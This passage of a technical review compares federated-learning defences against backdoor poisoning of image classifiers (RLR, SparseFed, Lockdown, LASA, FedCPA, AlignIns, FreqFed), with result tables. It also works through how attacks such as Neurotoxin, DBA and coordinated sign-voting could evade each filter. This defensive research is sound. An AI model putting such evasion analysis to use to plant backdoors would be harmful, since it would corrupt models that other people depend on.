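Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel proposed RLR in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. They expected malicious and honest clients to push at least some parameters in opposite directions, since only the malicious ones want a model with a backdoor. For each coordinate n, the server adds up the signs of the clients' changes and compares the total with a threshold q. Its learning rate there is

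η[n] = η if |Σᵢ sgn(Δᵢ[n])| ≥ q, and −η otherwise.

The server multiplies the average update by this rate. AlignIns takes a similar vote but uses it to reject clients. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, RLR works as follows.

| Clients raising / lowering the parameter | Sum of signs | Server's step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 6 | follows the average |
| 7 / 3 | 4 | follows the average |
| 6 / 4 | 2 | reverses the average |
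| 5 / 5 | 0 | reverses the average |

Suppose six honest clients raise a parameter by 0.02 and four malicious ones lower it by 0.10. The average is −0.028, and RLR reverses it, so the server changes the parameter by +0.028, in the honest direction. But if the honest clients raise it by 0.10 and the malicious ones lower it by 0.02, the average is +0.052, and the reversal moves the parameter by −0.052, as the attacker wanted, because RLR cannot identify which side is malicious.

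The paper allows any threshold between f + 1 and n − f, for f malicious clients out of n. The lower limit stops the malicious clients from reaching the threshold alone when the honest signs cancel out. The upper limit is too high, because if all the honest clients agree and the malicious ones oppose them, the signs sum to n − 2f, and any threshold above that lets the attacker reverse any step. A threshold can be at least f + 1 and at most n − 2f only if 3f + 1 ≤ n. Ten clients with a threshold of 4 can therefore tolerate three malicious clients but not four.

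Even when only three attackers push a parameter, if the seven honest clients have no common direction on it, the signs will by chance sum to at least 4 in the attackers' favour half the time.

In the main tests, 10% of clients were malicious and added a plus-shaped trigger to half of their images of one class. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent.

| Data | No defence | RLR |
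|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 93.4 / 100 | 92.9 / 0 |
| Digits from 3,383 writers, non-IID | 98.5 / 99.5 | 95.2 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 79.4 / 88.6 | 77.5 / 9.0 |

The 9.0% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 6.6% without an attack. RLR gave similar results with three other triggers, except in one Fashion-MNIST run where a copyright logo still worked on 98.7% of images. Adding a little noise brought that figure to zero, so the 98.7% may be a misprint or the result of an unlucky run.

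Because RLR reverses steps, it can also remove a backdoor that is already in the global model, which rejecting clients does not do directly. In one Fashion-MNIST run, RLR started at round 41, when the backdoor worked every time. By round 124, the attack success rate was zero and accuracy was 93.1%. On the non-IID digits, with the threshold of 7 from the main tests, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 2% but climbed back to 45% by round 500. A threshold of 8 kept it at 1.4% but lowered accuracy by about five points.

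### Tracing the important parameters

To see why RLR works, Ozdayi and colleagues used the two Fisher-based lists mentioned earlier, which contain the 100 parameters that matter most for the attacker's label and the 100 that matter most for the correct one. After each round, they updated the lists and checked whether the server's step on each parameter reduced or increased the corresponding loss. They combined the results into a running score of honest influence minus malicious influence.

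Under plain averaging, the score soon became negative and the model learned the backdoor. With RLR, it stayed positive and the loss on the backdoor task rose. Both results held on IID and non-IID data, although the paper describes the score as only loosely correlated with the backdoor loss.

The result is consistent with the idea that honest clients win the contest over these parameters, but it is weaker evidence that the contest takes place on only a few of the model's parameters. The model had about 1.2 million parameters, and the experiment doesn't include a comparison with 100 random ones. Fisher values also depend on what the model has already learned, so the lists change once a backdoor succeeds or fails.

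### The cost of honest disagreement

RLR also reverses steps when honest clients disagree with each other. Suppose there are ten honest clients, no attacker and a threshold of 4. The table below shows the share of steps the server reverses, depending on the probability that each client independently has the common sign (first column).

| Probability that a client has the common sign | Steps reversed |
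|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 50% (no common direction) | 66% |

Clients with uneven data agree less often, so the server undoes more of their training. On a reversed coordinate, the server moves against the average of the honest updates, which tends to increase the loss, whereas setting the step to zero would only slow learning. RLR's convergence theorem assumes that the probability of a reversal stays below 25%, and in this example 70% agreement already violates that condition.

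A larger share of malicious clients calls for a higher threshold, which lowers accuracy. With 40 clients and IID data, Ozdayi and colleagues used thresholds of 12, 16 and 20 when 20%, 30% and 40% of clients were malicious. The attack success rate was zero each time, but accuracy fell to 89.6%, 86.6% and 82.5%, compared with about 93% for plain averaging.

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested RLR at several levels of data skew. It trained a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, four of them malicious, and set RLR's threshold to 8. The table shows accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

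| Dirichlet parameter | No defence | RLR | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (most uneven) | 84.3 / 74.8 | 64.5 / 82.5 | 80.6 / 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 88.8 / 86.4 | 72.9 / 29.5 | 86.1 / 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 89.2 / 74.7 | 82.9 / 24.5 | 88.0 / 3.9 |
| IID | 90.8 / 66.1 | 85.5 / 4.3 | 90.1 / 7.1 |

RLR's accuracy loss grows from about 5 points on IID data to about 20 on the most uneven data, where it also fails to stop the backdoor. One possible reason is that honest clients disagree too much to outvote the attacker reliably, so some reversals help the backdoor.

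### RLR in the FeRA comparison

RLR can have drawbacks on IID data too. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) compares RLR with FeRA, the defence it proposes, so the test is not neutral. FeRA runs the clients' models on 64 clean images and looks for internal activations that vary unusually little. It also checks for inflated updates and coordination between clients, and reduces the weight of suspicious clients to a tenth.

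In the main test, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and 10% of all clients were malicious. Training ran for 2,000 rounds before six kinds of backdoor attack began. These are the averages on IID CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.71 | 87.79 | 92.78 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.12 | 76.69 | 86.93 |
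| FLAME | 87.94 | 84.42 | 15.07 |
| RLR | 79.26 | 76.68 | 3.46 |
| FeRA | 88.42 | 87.42 | 2.17 |

The printed averages differ slightly from the averages of the individual results, which are 76.96% accuracy for RLR and 87.68% for no defence. Either way, RLR nearly eliminates the backdoors but lowers accuracy by about 11 points. Most of that loss comes from the defence itself, since RLR lowers accuracy by 9.5 points even when nobody attacks. The long training before the attacks may contribute. Near convergence, honest clients' updates have little direction in common, and with only ten votes per coordinate, many coordinates would fall short of the threshold by chance.

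The size of the loss is uncertain, however. On IID CIFAR-10 without an attack, Huang, Hu and colleagues found a loss of about four points. Obioma and colleagues also report the same 79.26% for RLR in a quite different test, where ten clients all participate in every round and some of them attack. RLR's accuracies in three of their tests (79.26%, 59.94% and 44.35%) are within about 0.1 points of those in the AlignIns paper by Xu and colleagues, which used a different network and number of clients. This may be a coincidence, but the two papers are weak evidence of independent replication.

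### Applying only the largest changes: SparseFed

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) is a defence designed for systems with many thousands of devices, each of which may take part only once, so the server can't build up a record of each client. Every round has four main steps.

1. Each client trains as usual and clips its update to a maximum length.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the result to a memory of changes that it has not yet applied.
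3. It applies the k entries of this memory with the largest absolute values to the global model.
4. It sets those k entries of the memory to zero and keeps the rest for later rounds.

For a ResNet9 with about 7 million parameters, k was 1,000, so it would take at least 7,000 rounds to change every parameter once.

This is meant to constrain the attacker, whose changes must be large to enter the top k while clipping limits their combined length. The defence depends on how strongly honest clients agree. In the earlier million-coordinate example, honest changes have no common direction. One attacker among 100 could put its permitted length of 10 into 1,000 coordinates, which would move each of them by about 0.003 in the average. Random variation in the honest average is about 0.001 per coordinate, so roughly 400 of the top 1,000 entries would be the attacker's. If honest clients shared at least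 1,000 clearly larger changes, the attacker's changes would stay in the memory.

They would not necessarily stay there permanently. In the five-client example, C's 0.20 raises the average in the fourth coordinate to 0.048. With k = 2, the server applies the first two coordinates and stores the 0.048. If every client sends the same update again, the stored value reaches 0.144 in the third round, exceeding the second coordinate's 0.12, and the server applies it in full. The memory therefore lets small but consistent changes take effect eventually, whether they come from honest clients or a patient attacker.

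Panda and colleagues also bound how far an attack can move the final model. For ordinary training, the bound on the distance between the attacked and unattacked models is

Λ(1 + dc)^Λ · ρ,

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates, d the number of parameters, ρ the attacker's influence per round and c a measure of how strongly each gradient entry reacts to a change in the model. With top-k selection, the bound becomes

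Λ(1 + 2kc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ),

where γ limits how much of an update the selection discards. Replacing d with 2k reflects the idea that an early error spreads through fewer coordinates. The formula still gives no practical guarantee. With k = 1,000, Λ = 10 and c = 1/4, the paper's value for a single-layer network, the factor (1 + 2kc)^Λ is about 10²⁷. A small k also makes γ large.

The experiments are more informative. The table below shows the attacker's success rate on each dataset. On the first three datasets, 2% of 100,000 simulated devices were malicious, each device had images of only one class, and the attacker wanted the model to mislabel 500 chosen images. On FEMNIST, 1,000 of 35,000 devices tried to make the model classify 7s as 1s. Malicious devices in the same round sent identical updates.

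| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | did not converge |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | did not converge |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Bulyan applies a selection rule such as Krum's, then a trimmed mean. All the defences in the table included clipping, so the difference between the first and last rows comes from the selection of coordinates.

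In the paper's own experiments, SparseFed reduced accuracy by more than the 1% maximum stated in the introduction. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 79.8% with k = 1,000, the value Panda and colleagues chose for their ResNet9 experiments, and to 87.0% with k = 50,000.

### Separate parameter subsets: Lockdown

Lockdown restricts each client to a subset of the parameters, by default a quarter of them. It grew out of an attempt to clean a poisoned model by pruning. Huang, Hu and colleagues found that in a federated model the backdoor's parameters looked much like the others. Pruning enough to cut the attack success rate to about 30% also lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. They concluded that a defence should keep malicious and honest training apart from the start.

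All clients begin with the same random subset of parameters. In each round, a client trains only the parameters in its subset, then drops the small share with the smallest weights. At the start of its next round, it adds the same number of parameters from outside the subset, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data. Each client's subset should gradually adapt to its data.

After the last round, Lockdown's server counts how many clients have each parameter in their subset. It keeps the parameters that at least 20 of the 40 clients include and sets the rest to zero, including any that only the four malicious clients use. Lockdown removes parameters once, before deployment, instead of correcting the direction of their changes.

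In the tests on uneven data above, Lockdown kept the attack success rate below 8% and lost one to four points of accuracy. Obioma and colleagues found it somewhat weaker with ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, where the attack success rate was 10.8% and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.4%. Lockdown also cuts communication to a quarter, because clients exchange only their own subsets with the server.

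It requires more of clients than RLR or SparseFed, which work with ordinary local training. The server can ignore changes outside the subset a client reports, but it can't verify whether the client chose that subset honestly. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested two attacks that exploit this.

| Malicious clients' behaviour | Attack success rate, IID | Attack success rate, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial subset throughout | 63.5% | 86.3% |
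| The same, but honest clients replace more parameters | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Use the subset that will survive the final vote | 44.7% | 86.3% |

The first attack works because, by default, honest clients replace at most 0.01% of the parameters at a time. Their subsets stay close to the shared starting point, so most of the attacker's parameters survive the vote. Raising the initial replacement rate to 10% stopped this attack and cost just over one point of accuracy. Lockdown has no remedy for the second attack, but it requires knowledge of the final subset or of the honest clients' subsets. (The paper prints identical non-IID results for the two attacks, which may be a copying error.)

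### Filtering by layer: LASA

LASA, from *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024), is a middle ground between correcting coordinates and rejecting clients. It first sparsifies the updates by setting some of their entries to zero, then filters them layer by layer. It can therefore discard one suspicious layer of a client's update and still use the others.

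In the million-coordinate example, checking each layer's norm can expose a change that barely affects the norm of the whole update. If the 1,000 altered coordinates all belong to one layer of 10,000 coordinates, the attacker's norm on that layer is 1.87 instead of 1.00, a rise of 87%, while the norm of the whole update rises by 1.2%. If the attacker spreads them evenly over 100 such layers, each layer's norm also rises by only 1.2%, so checking the layers separately doesn't help.

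To filter a client's layers, the server has to read that client's update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The other three defences could in principle use secure aggregation, because their selection rules need only sums. RLR needs the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, SparseFed needs the sum of the clipped updates, and Lockdown needs the sum of the updates and the number of clients using each parameter. But a server that sees only sums can't check whether a client reported its true signs or clipped its update, so the clients would have to prove that they did.

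## Results on attacks the defences were not designed for

Most of the results so far come from each defence's designers, who also chose the attacks. Other papers test FedCPA, AlignIns and FreqFed as baselines, using attacks and data the designers did not choose. These tests give a better idea of how much a defence's success depends on which coordinates an attack changes.

### New triggers, new coordinates and adaptive attacks

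An attack can be new because it uses a different trigger, changes different coordinates or exploits knowledge of the defence. With a new trigger, such as a striped wall instead of a patch, malicious clients still train in the usual way, so their updates may look much the same to the server. An attack that changes different coordinates tests the selection rule directly. An adaptive attack tests whether someone who knows the rule can satisfy it. Fenaux and colleagues expect that this is possible for AlignIns.

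DBA often serves as the harder test of a defence, but it both splits the trigger among clients and uses more attackers than the single-client attack it is usually compared with. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated these two changes in 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. With equal tuning budgets, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The server-side filters they tested removed split-trigger and full-trigger updates alike, so DBA mainly tests a defence against a new trigger.

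Splitting the trigger into pieces makes the attack's success harder to measure. In models trained on pieces, the most effective single piece had a median success rate 86% as high as the full trigger's, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. None of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues checked had tested the pieces separately, so a low success rate on the full trigger may not mean that every piece is harmless.

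### What each selection rule should notice

With a ResNet18 and the default settings, FedCPA's top and bottom sets contain 110,000 parameters each, and AlignIns checks 3.3 million signs per client. These counts help predict which defence should detect which attack.

Ordinary training on triggered images and PGD both change many coordinates slightly. FedCPA should detect such an attack if it reshuffles both ends of the importance ranking, and AlignIns should detect one that reverses enough of the client's largest changes. FreqFed improves on a plain distance only where neighbouring positions change in similar ways. Fisher weights don't help much. If an attacker in the earlier million-coordinate example adds 0.0016 to every coordinate, the squared length of its update rises by about 2.5% with or without the weights.

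Other attacks change coordinates that honest clients rarely change. The best known is *Neurotoxin* (2022), which makes backdoors last longer because honest training does not overwrite them. FedCPA should be well suited to detecting it, because parameters that barely change have low importance scores, so many of these coordinates should be in the bottom set until the attacker changes them. AlignIns should also detect it, because it selects each client's own largest changes. Honest signs are close to random on rarely changed coordinates, so a lone attacker's signs would match the majority only about half the time. FreqFed has no particular advantage if the coordinates are scattered. Fisher weighting should hide the attack unless the malicious client honestly includes its triggered images in the calculation.

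When an attack changes only one or a few layers, AlignIns and FedCPA could detect it much more easily in a large layer than in a small one. In a ten-class ResNet18, a large convolutional layer has about 2.4 million weights and the final layer has 5,120. Reversing half the signs in the final layer would lower a client's agreement in AlignIns by less than 0.1 percentage points. In FedCPA, the final layer could replace at most 5,120 members of a set of 110,000, which would reduce the Jaccard similarity from 1 to 0.91. FDCR could detect an attack on the final layer if the predictions depend strongly on that layer.

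The most concentrated attacks change a few sensitive weights or a small subnetwork (a narrow path of neurons through the model). If an attacker alters 1,000 weights, the Jaccard similarity in FedCPA stays above 0.98 and the sign agreement in AlignIns falls by at most 0.03 points. FreqFed again does no better than a distance filter. Only Fisher weighting should expose the attack, and it requires the client to report its Fisher values honestly.

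Most of the results for comparison come from three papers that propose other defences. Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested FedCPA in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Abacha and colleagues tested AlignIns, and Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested FreqFed in *TrojanDam*. The table also includes results from tests by the defences' own designers, which are marked. Each cell gives the prediction, then the attack success rate in per cent, first without the defence and then with it. "No test found" marks a combination with no known published result.

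| Coordinates changed | FedCPA | FDCR | AlignIns | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, slightly | Should notice. CIFAR-10: 96 → 38; CIFAR-100: 97 → 1 | Should notice in part. 55–100 → 6–22 (own tests) | Should notice if large changes reverse. CIFAR-10: 100 → 88; CIFAR-100: 99 → 0.2 | Should notice only if neighbours change alike. CIFAR-10: 65–96 → 69–92 |
| Those honest clients rarely change | Should notice. No test found | Should miss it. No test found | Should notice if attackers are few. CIFAR-10: 100 → 93; CIFAR-100: 96 → 0.2 | No better than distance. CIFAR-10: 64–95 → 58–77; Reddit: 100 → 0 (own test) |
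| One or a few layers | Should notice in large layers. 10–18 → 0.5–4 | Should notice in sensitive layers. No test found | Should notice in large layers. No test found | Unclear. No test found |
| A few weights | Should miss it. No test found | Should notice, given honest reports. No test found | Should miss it. F3BA: 94 → 2–5 (own test) | No better than distance. No test found |

Half of the 16 combinations have no known test, and one result, that AlignIns stopped F3BA, contradicts its prediction. Dai and colleagues describe F3BA as altering a small fraction of the weights that matter least to the main task. But even one per cent of ResNet18 is 110,000 weights. Altering that many is enough to lower the agreement in AlignIns by about three points, which could stand out if honest clients agree closely.

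F3BA would be an especially useful test of FedCPA because it ranks weights by the product of weight and gradient, which is close to FedCPA's importance score. It should therefore disturb the bottom sets that contributed most to detection in the tests by Han and colleagues.

The evidence on attacks against the most sensitive weights comes from research on attacks rather than defences. In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) report that an untargeted attack of this kind was effective against eight robust aggregation rules, none of which is among the four defences in the table.

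### FedCPA against four backdoor attacks

Gai and colleagues compared FedCPA with their own defence, CLIP-Fed, which clusters the clients and then cleans the global model using CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They simulated 100 clients with a pathological non-IID split. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10-LT, a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

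Two of the attacks, BadNets and DBA, also appeared in the AlignIns tests. LayerAttack and AFA both poison critical layers, and AFA is designed to defeat defences that check signs. The table gives attack success rates (%) without a defence and with FedCPA.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.1 → 38.4 | 80.2 → 4.2 | 97.1 → 1.2 |
| DBA | 91.7 → 35.1 | 62.0 → 3.5 | 93.7 → 1.2 |
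| LayerAttack | 14.2 → 1.8 | 14.2 → 3.8 | 10.5 → 0.5 |
| AFA | 18.1 → 4.0 | 17.2 → 3.9 | 13.5 → 0.6 |

FedCPA's accuracy was at most 1.2 points below that of plain averaging. On CIFAR-10-LT, it came closest to CLIP-Fed of the defences compared, with attack success rates 0.1 to 3.5 points higher.

FedCPA's weakest results are for BadNets and DBA on ordinary CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues had also used a fixed patch, but in their main CIFAR-10 tests the attack succeeded at most 21.9% of the time, so changing the experimental setting did more harm than changing the attack. Neither FedCPA nor FLAME was better throughout. FLAME held BadNets to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 but let it reach 38.0% on CIFAR-100, where FedCPA almost eliminated it.

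FedCPA performed almost the same against DBA as against BadNets, which fits Lian and colleagues' finding that splitting a trigger has little effect on server-side filters.

The low success rates for LayerAttack and AFA are weak evidence for FedCPA, because neither attack exceeded 18.1% even without a defence. Gai and colleagues count only triggered images from other classes, so ordinary classification errors probably account for much of the remaining success rate. Testing FedCPA properly would require a layer attack that succeeds against plain averaging. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that changes to specific layers can achieve high success rates and get past existing defences.

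Abacha and colleagues' own defence, FedSurrogate, could be a better match for such attacks because it selects layers rather than individual parameters.

1. The server measures the average cosine distance between clients' updates in each layer.
2. It picks the five layers with the greatest disagreement and clusters the clients on those layers alone.
3. It corrects the clustering with a second check on fixed layers and each client's record from earlier rounds.
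4. In the updates it still considers malicious, it replaces the five layers with those of a similar trusted client.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedSurrogate identified at least 98.8% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged between 2% and 9% of honest ones. The tests covered single-trigger, DBA and Neurotoxin attacks, but no attack aimed at particular layers. Uneven data across clients can also make their updates to a layer differ, so the five layers FedSurrogate selects may not be the ones that carry the backdoor.

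### AlignIns and the different versions of Neurotoxin

Abacha and colleagues attribute AlignIns' weakness to attacks such as Neurotoxin, which place the backdoor in coordinates that change little and preserve the update's overall direction, but their detailed results suggest a different cause. They tested AlignIns with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Each cell lists, in per cent, the attack success rate, the share of malicious clients rejected and the share of honest clients rejected.

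| Dataset | Single trigger | DBA | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 / 35.7 / 49.2 | 5.1 / 81.2 / 41.2 | 0.1 / 99.3 / 27.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.4 / 29.7 / 57.5 | 95.0 / 37.5 / 58.0 | 95.9 / 32.8 / 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8 / 33.5 / 40.3 | 1.0 / 35.0 / 42.2 | 93.2 / 30.5 / 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 / 100 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 100 / 9.7 | 0.2 / 95.8 / 28.9 |

If Neurotoxin's choice of coordinates were the problem, AlignIns should do much better against the single trigger. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST it failed against both, and on MNIST it caught almost every Neurotoxin client but only about a third of those using the single trigger. The dataset influenced the result more than the coordinates did. (The low DBA figure on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weaker attack, which reached only 46.4% without a defence.)

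On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, AlignIns rejected a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones, so rejecting clients at random would have worked better. The radius of 1 helps explain this, since it can exclude about half of all clients even if no client stands out. AlignIns rejected 40% to 58% of honest clients on these two datasets, but only 6% to 29% on CIFAR-100, where the malicious clients stood out.

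FLAME rejected at least 99.8% of malicious clients in all 12 tests, along with about 32% of honest ones. It may have caught so many malicious clients because they made five passes over their data while honest clients made two, which would tend to make the malicious updates longer. FLAME's comparison of whole models is sensitive to update length, while AlignIns' two checks are not.

Zhang and colleagues obtained very different results for AlignIns when they used it as a baseline for FedDAB. Their Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 3.1%, 3.0% and 6.0% against AlignIns with 30%, 40% and 50% of clients malicious. Their data were less uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, and their attack changed different coordinates. Abacha and colleagues describe Neurotoxin as using coordinates that honest clients rarely update. Zhang and colleagues restrict it to the 75% of coordinates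 where the global model has the largest weights, which honest clients may update often. Xu and colleagues had used the 75% that mattered least in the previous update. Both rules restrict the attack only mildly, because they leave three quarters of the network open to it.

Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that their version of Neurotoxin behaves like an ordinary attack. They tested the masked sign check alone on CIFAR-100, with 30% of clients malicious and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The success rate was 12.0% for Neurotoxin and between 12.3% and 12.9% for the three other attacks. When they used both of FedDAB's checks without its changes to local training, restricting the sign check to the top half of coordinates lowered Neurotoxin's success rate from 5.4% to 1.1% and BadNets's from 5.7% to 1.4%. The results don't show how well AlignIns would work against a backdoor confined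 to truly idle coordinates.

### FreqFed against one persistent attacker

Dai and colleagues tested FreqFed over a much longer attack. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and a malicious client attacked for 600 rounds, starting when the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 78%. They combined four triggers with three ways of training the malicious model, so the results can separate the effect of a new trigger from that of a new coordinate pattern. The blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, the semantic trigger is a car in front of a striped wall, edge-case triggers are rare inputs, and TaCT relabels triggered images from one class only. Chameleon, like Neurotoxin, is designed to make backdoors last.

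The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the last 20 rounds, without a filter and with FreqFed. The runs without a filter still clipped the updates.

| Trigger | PGD | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 78.7 → 79.6 | 79.5 → 72.3 | 78.9 → 49.9 |
| Semantic | 65.3 → 69.1 | 64.4 → 77.3 | 63.3 → 81.4 |
| Edge-case | 70.4 → 69.9 | 67.3 → 58.0 | 51.7 → 26.5 |
| TaCT | 96.3 → 91.9 | 95.1 → 71.2 | 97.4 → 76.5 |

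FreqFed reduced the success rate in eight of the 12 cases but never stopped the backdoor. Averaged over the four triggers, the success rate with FreqFed was 69.7% under Neurotoxin and 77.6% under PGD, so Neurotoxin was no harder to defend against. The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the training method. Triggers that the attacker optimises for the model were also effective. With PFedBA, the more successful of two such attacks, the success rate was 96.8% after only 100 rounds, compared with 97.5% without a filter.

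The semantic trigger worked better with FreqFed than without it. A filter can cause this by rejecting honest clients and keeping the attacker. If it keeps six of ten clients, including the malicious one, the attacker's share of the average rises from a tenth to a sixth.

Fereidooni and colleagues had reported attack success rates close to zero in most of their tests of FreqFed. The length of the attack probably explains part of the difference. In an example that Dai and colleagues plotted, FreqFed caught about 80% of malicious updates during the first 100 rounds, but the rest gradually built up the backdoor, and detection then declined. Once the global model carries part of the backdoor, a malicious client needs smaller changes to maintain it, so its model looks more like the others. Attacks on FreqFed succeeded less often when the malicious client trained in larger steps, at a rate of 55.3%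 instead of 72.3% for the blended trigger under Neurotoxin. We would expect this of a filter that measures something close to distance.

The attack paper *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) similarly reports that 3DFed failed to get past FreqFed, but that an attack that stayed within the region of honest updates often succeeded.

Dai and colleagues' own defence, TrojanDam, keeps otherwise idle parts of the network active so that a backdoor has less capacity to use. It doesn't try to identify malicious clients. Before each round, the server trains the global model on a mix of unrelated images, some with random labels and others labelled with the model's own predictions. It applies the resulting changes to about 15% of the parameters, in the convolutional filters that respond most to the random labels. Honest clients then return models in which these filters are still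 active, and this counteracts the malicious changes when the server averages the models.

With the blended trigger under Neurotoxin, TrojanDam lowered the attack's success rate to 10.0% and reduced accuracy by about three points. This supports the idea behind FedCPA that poisoning uses idle parameters, and does so more directly than FedCPA's detection results, because TrojanDam intervenes on those parameters and the backdoor weakens. But random labels may also interfere with a backdoor in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the backdoor would otherwise have used idle parameters.

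### When a majority of honest clients is not enough

AlignIns failed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and FreqFed failed against a single attacker, even though most clients were honest in each case. Those failures come from what the defences measure and how they separate malicious clients from honest ones. FedCPA's worst failure, by contrast, depends on the share of clients that are malicious. Gai and colleagues varied this share under BadNets on CIFAR-10-LT and obtained the following attack success rates.

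| Malicious share | No defence | FedCPA | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 97.6% | 96.5% | 10.6% |

At 30%, honest clients still outnumber malicious ones by more than two to one. But FedCPA rewards similarity, and malicious clients that share an objective may resemble one another more than honest clients with uneven data do. Let a be the average similarity between two honest clients, c that between two malicious clients and b that between an honest and a malicious client. With a malicious share f, an honest client's average similarity to the others is (1 − f)a + fb, and a malicious client's is fc + (1 − f)b. The malicious client scores higher when

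f > (a − b) / ((a − b) + (c − b)).

If both groups are equally consistent (a = c), the tipping point is one half. If instead a = 1.4, b = 1.2 and c = 1.7 on FedCPA's scale from 0 to 4, the tipping point is about 29%. When 20% of clients are malicious, honest clients score 1.36 and malicious clients 1.30. At 30%, malicious clients score slightly higher, 1.35 to 1.34. FedCPA's scaling turns small differences in score into large differences in weight, which could explain why the defence collapses so suddenly.

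These similarities are invented, and Gai and colleagues did not measure the real ones. FedCPA also compares updates with the previous global model, which should favour honest clients at first, but this protection could fail if the server samples too many malicious clients in a round. If it sampled ten of the 100 clients per round (the paper does not report the number), malicious clients would form a majority in 0.4% of rounds when they made up 20% of all clients, 4% of rounds at 30% and 15% at 40%. One such round could let in a backdoor and corrupt the global model used for comparison in the next round. Selecting different parameters would help only if honest clients agreed on them more closely than malicious clients do.

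AlignIns is vulnerable in its vote on coordinates that honest clients rarely change. The table shows how often the vote agrees with a malicious client when there are 20 clients, assuming that honest signs on these coordinates are random and all malicious clients choose the same sign.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Agreement with the principal sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 91% |
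| 8 | 98% |

In the earlier example, honest clients agreed with the majority on important coordinates 90% of the time. Six coordinated attackers could reach the same rate of agreement on idle coordinates, because the honest votes there largely cancel out. Real attackers would coordinate less well, and AlignIns also rejects unusually high agreement. But the calculation suggests that AlignIns becomes less likely to detect such an attack well before half the clients are malicious.

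FreqFed can work better when more clients are malicious. Dai and colleagues found that the success rate of Neurotoxin with the blended trigger against FreqFed fell from 50.9% to 15.6% and then 12.9% as the malicious share of clients rose from 20% to 30% and then 40%. Several similar malicious models may form their own group, which HDBSCAN can separate from the honest clients more easily than a single nearby model. FoolsGold, which looks for clients that resemble one another, kept the rate between 10% and 14% in the same tests. But grouping doesn't explain the DBA results. With 40% of clients malicious, DBA succeeded 92.0% of the time against FreqFed and 10.4% against FoolsGold.

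Zhang and colleagues tested FedDAB with a malicious majority. Averaged over three datasets and two levels of data skew, Neurotoxin's success rate rose from 3.3% with half the clients malicious to 6.4% at 60% and 13.7% at 70%. The increase is surprisingly small, since a malicious majority determines both the medians and the principal signs. FedDAB's changes to local training may make honest clients consistent enough to pass the filter, but the checks themselves do not favour them once they are in the minority.

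## Independent tests and what their settings decide

The papers that tested FedCPA, AlignIns and FreqFed as baselines each proposed a rival defence. Four evaluations from 2025 compare defences without proposing one. *SoK*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences. *BackFed*, by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, is a benchmark for backdoors only. *Breaking the Illusion*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, tests nine backdoor defences on unevenly divided data. Khan and colleagues surveyed how 50 papers evaluate their defences and re-examined three defences.

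| Evaluation | FedCPA, FDCR or AlignIns | FreqFed | Other rules that use selected coordinates or signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Auror, SignGuard, FoolsGold |
| Dao and colleagues | No | No | RLR, FoolsGold |
| Ye and colleagues | No | Yes | FoolsGold and FL-Defender (last layer only) |
| Khan and colleagues | No | No | None |

So these evaluations provide direct evidence only on FreqFed. For the other three defences, we have to rely on evidence about older or simpler rules that work in a similar way.

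### Distance filters and an early selection rule

Zhang and colleagues tested every attack against every defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data. In one training scheme, clients sent a single gradient step per round, and in the other, they trained for several steps before sending an update. This gave 2,040 settings.

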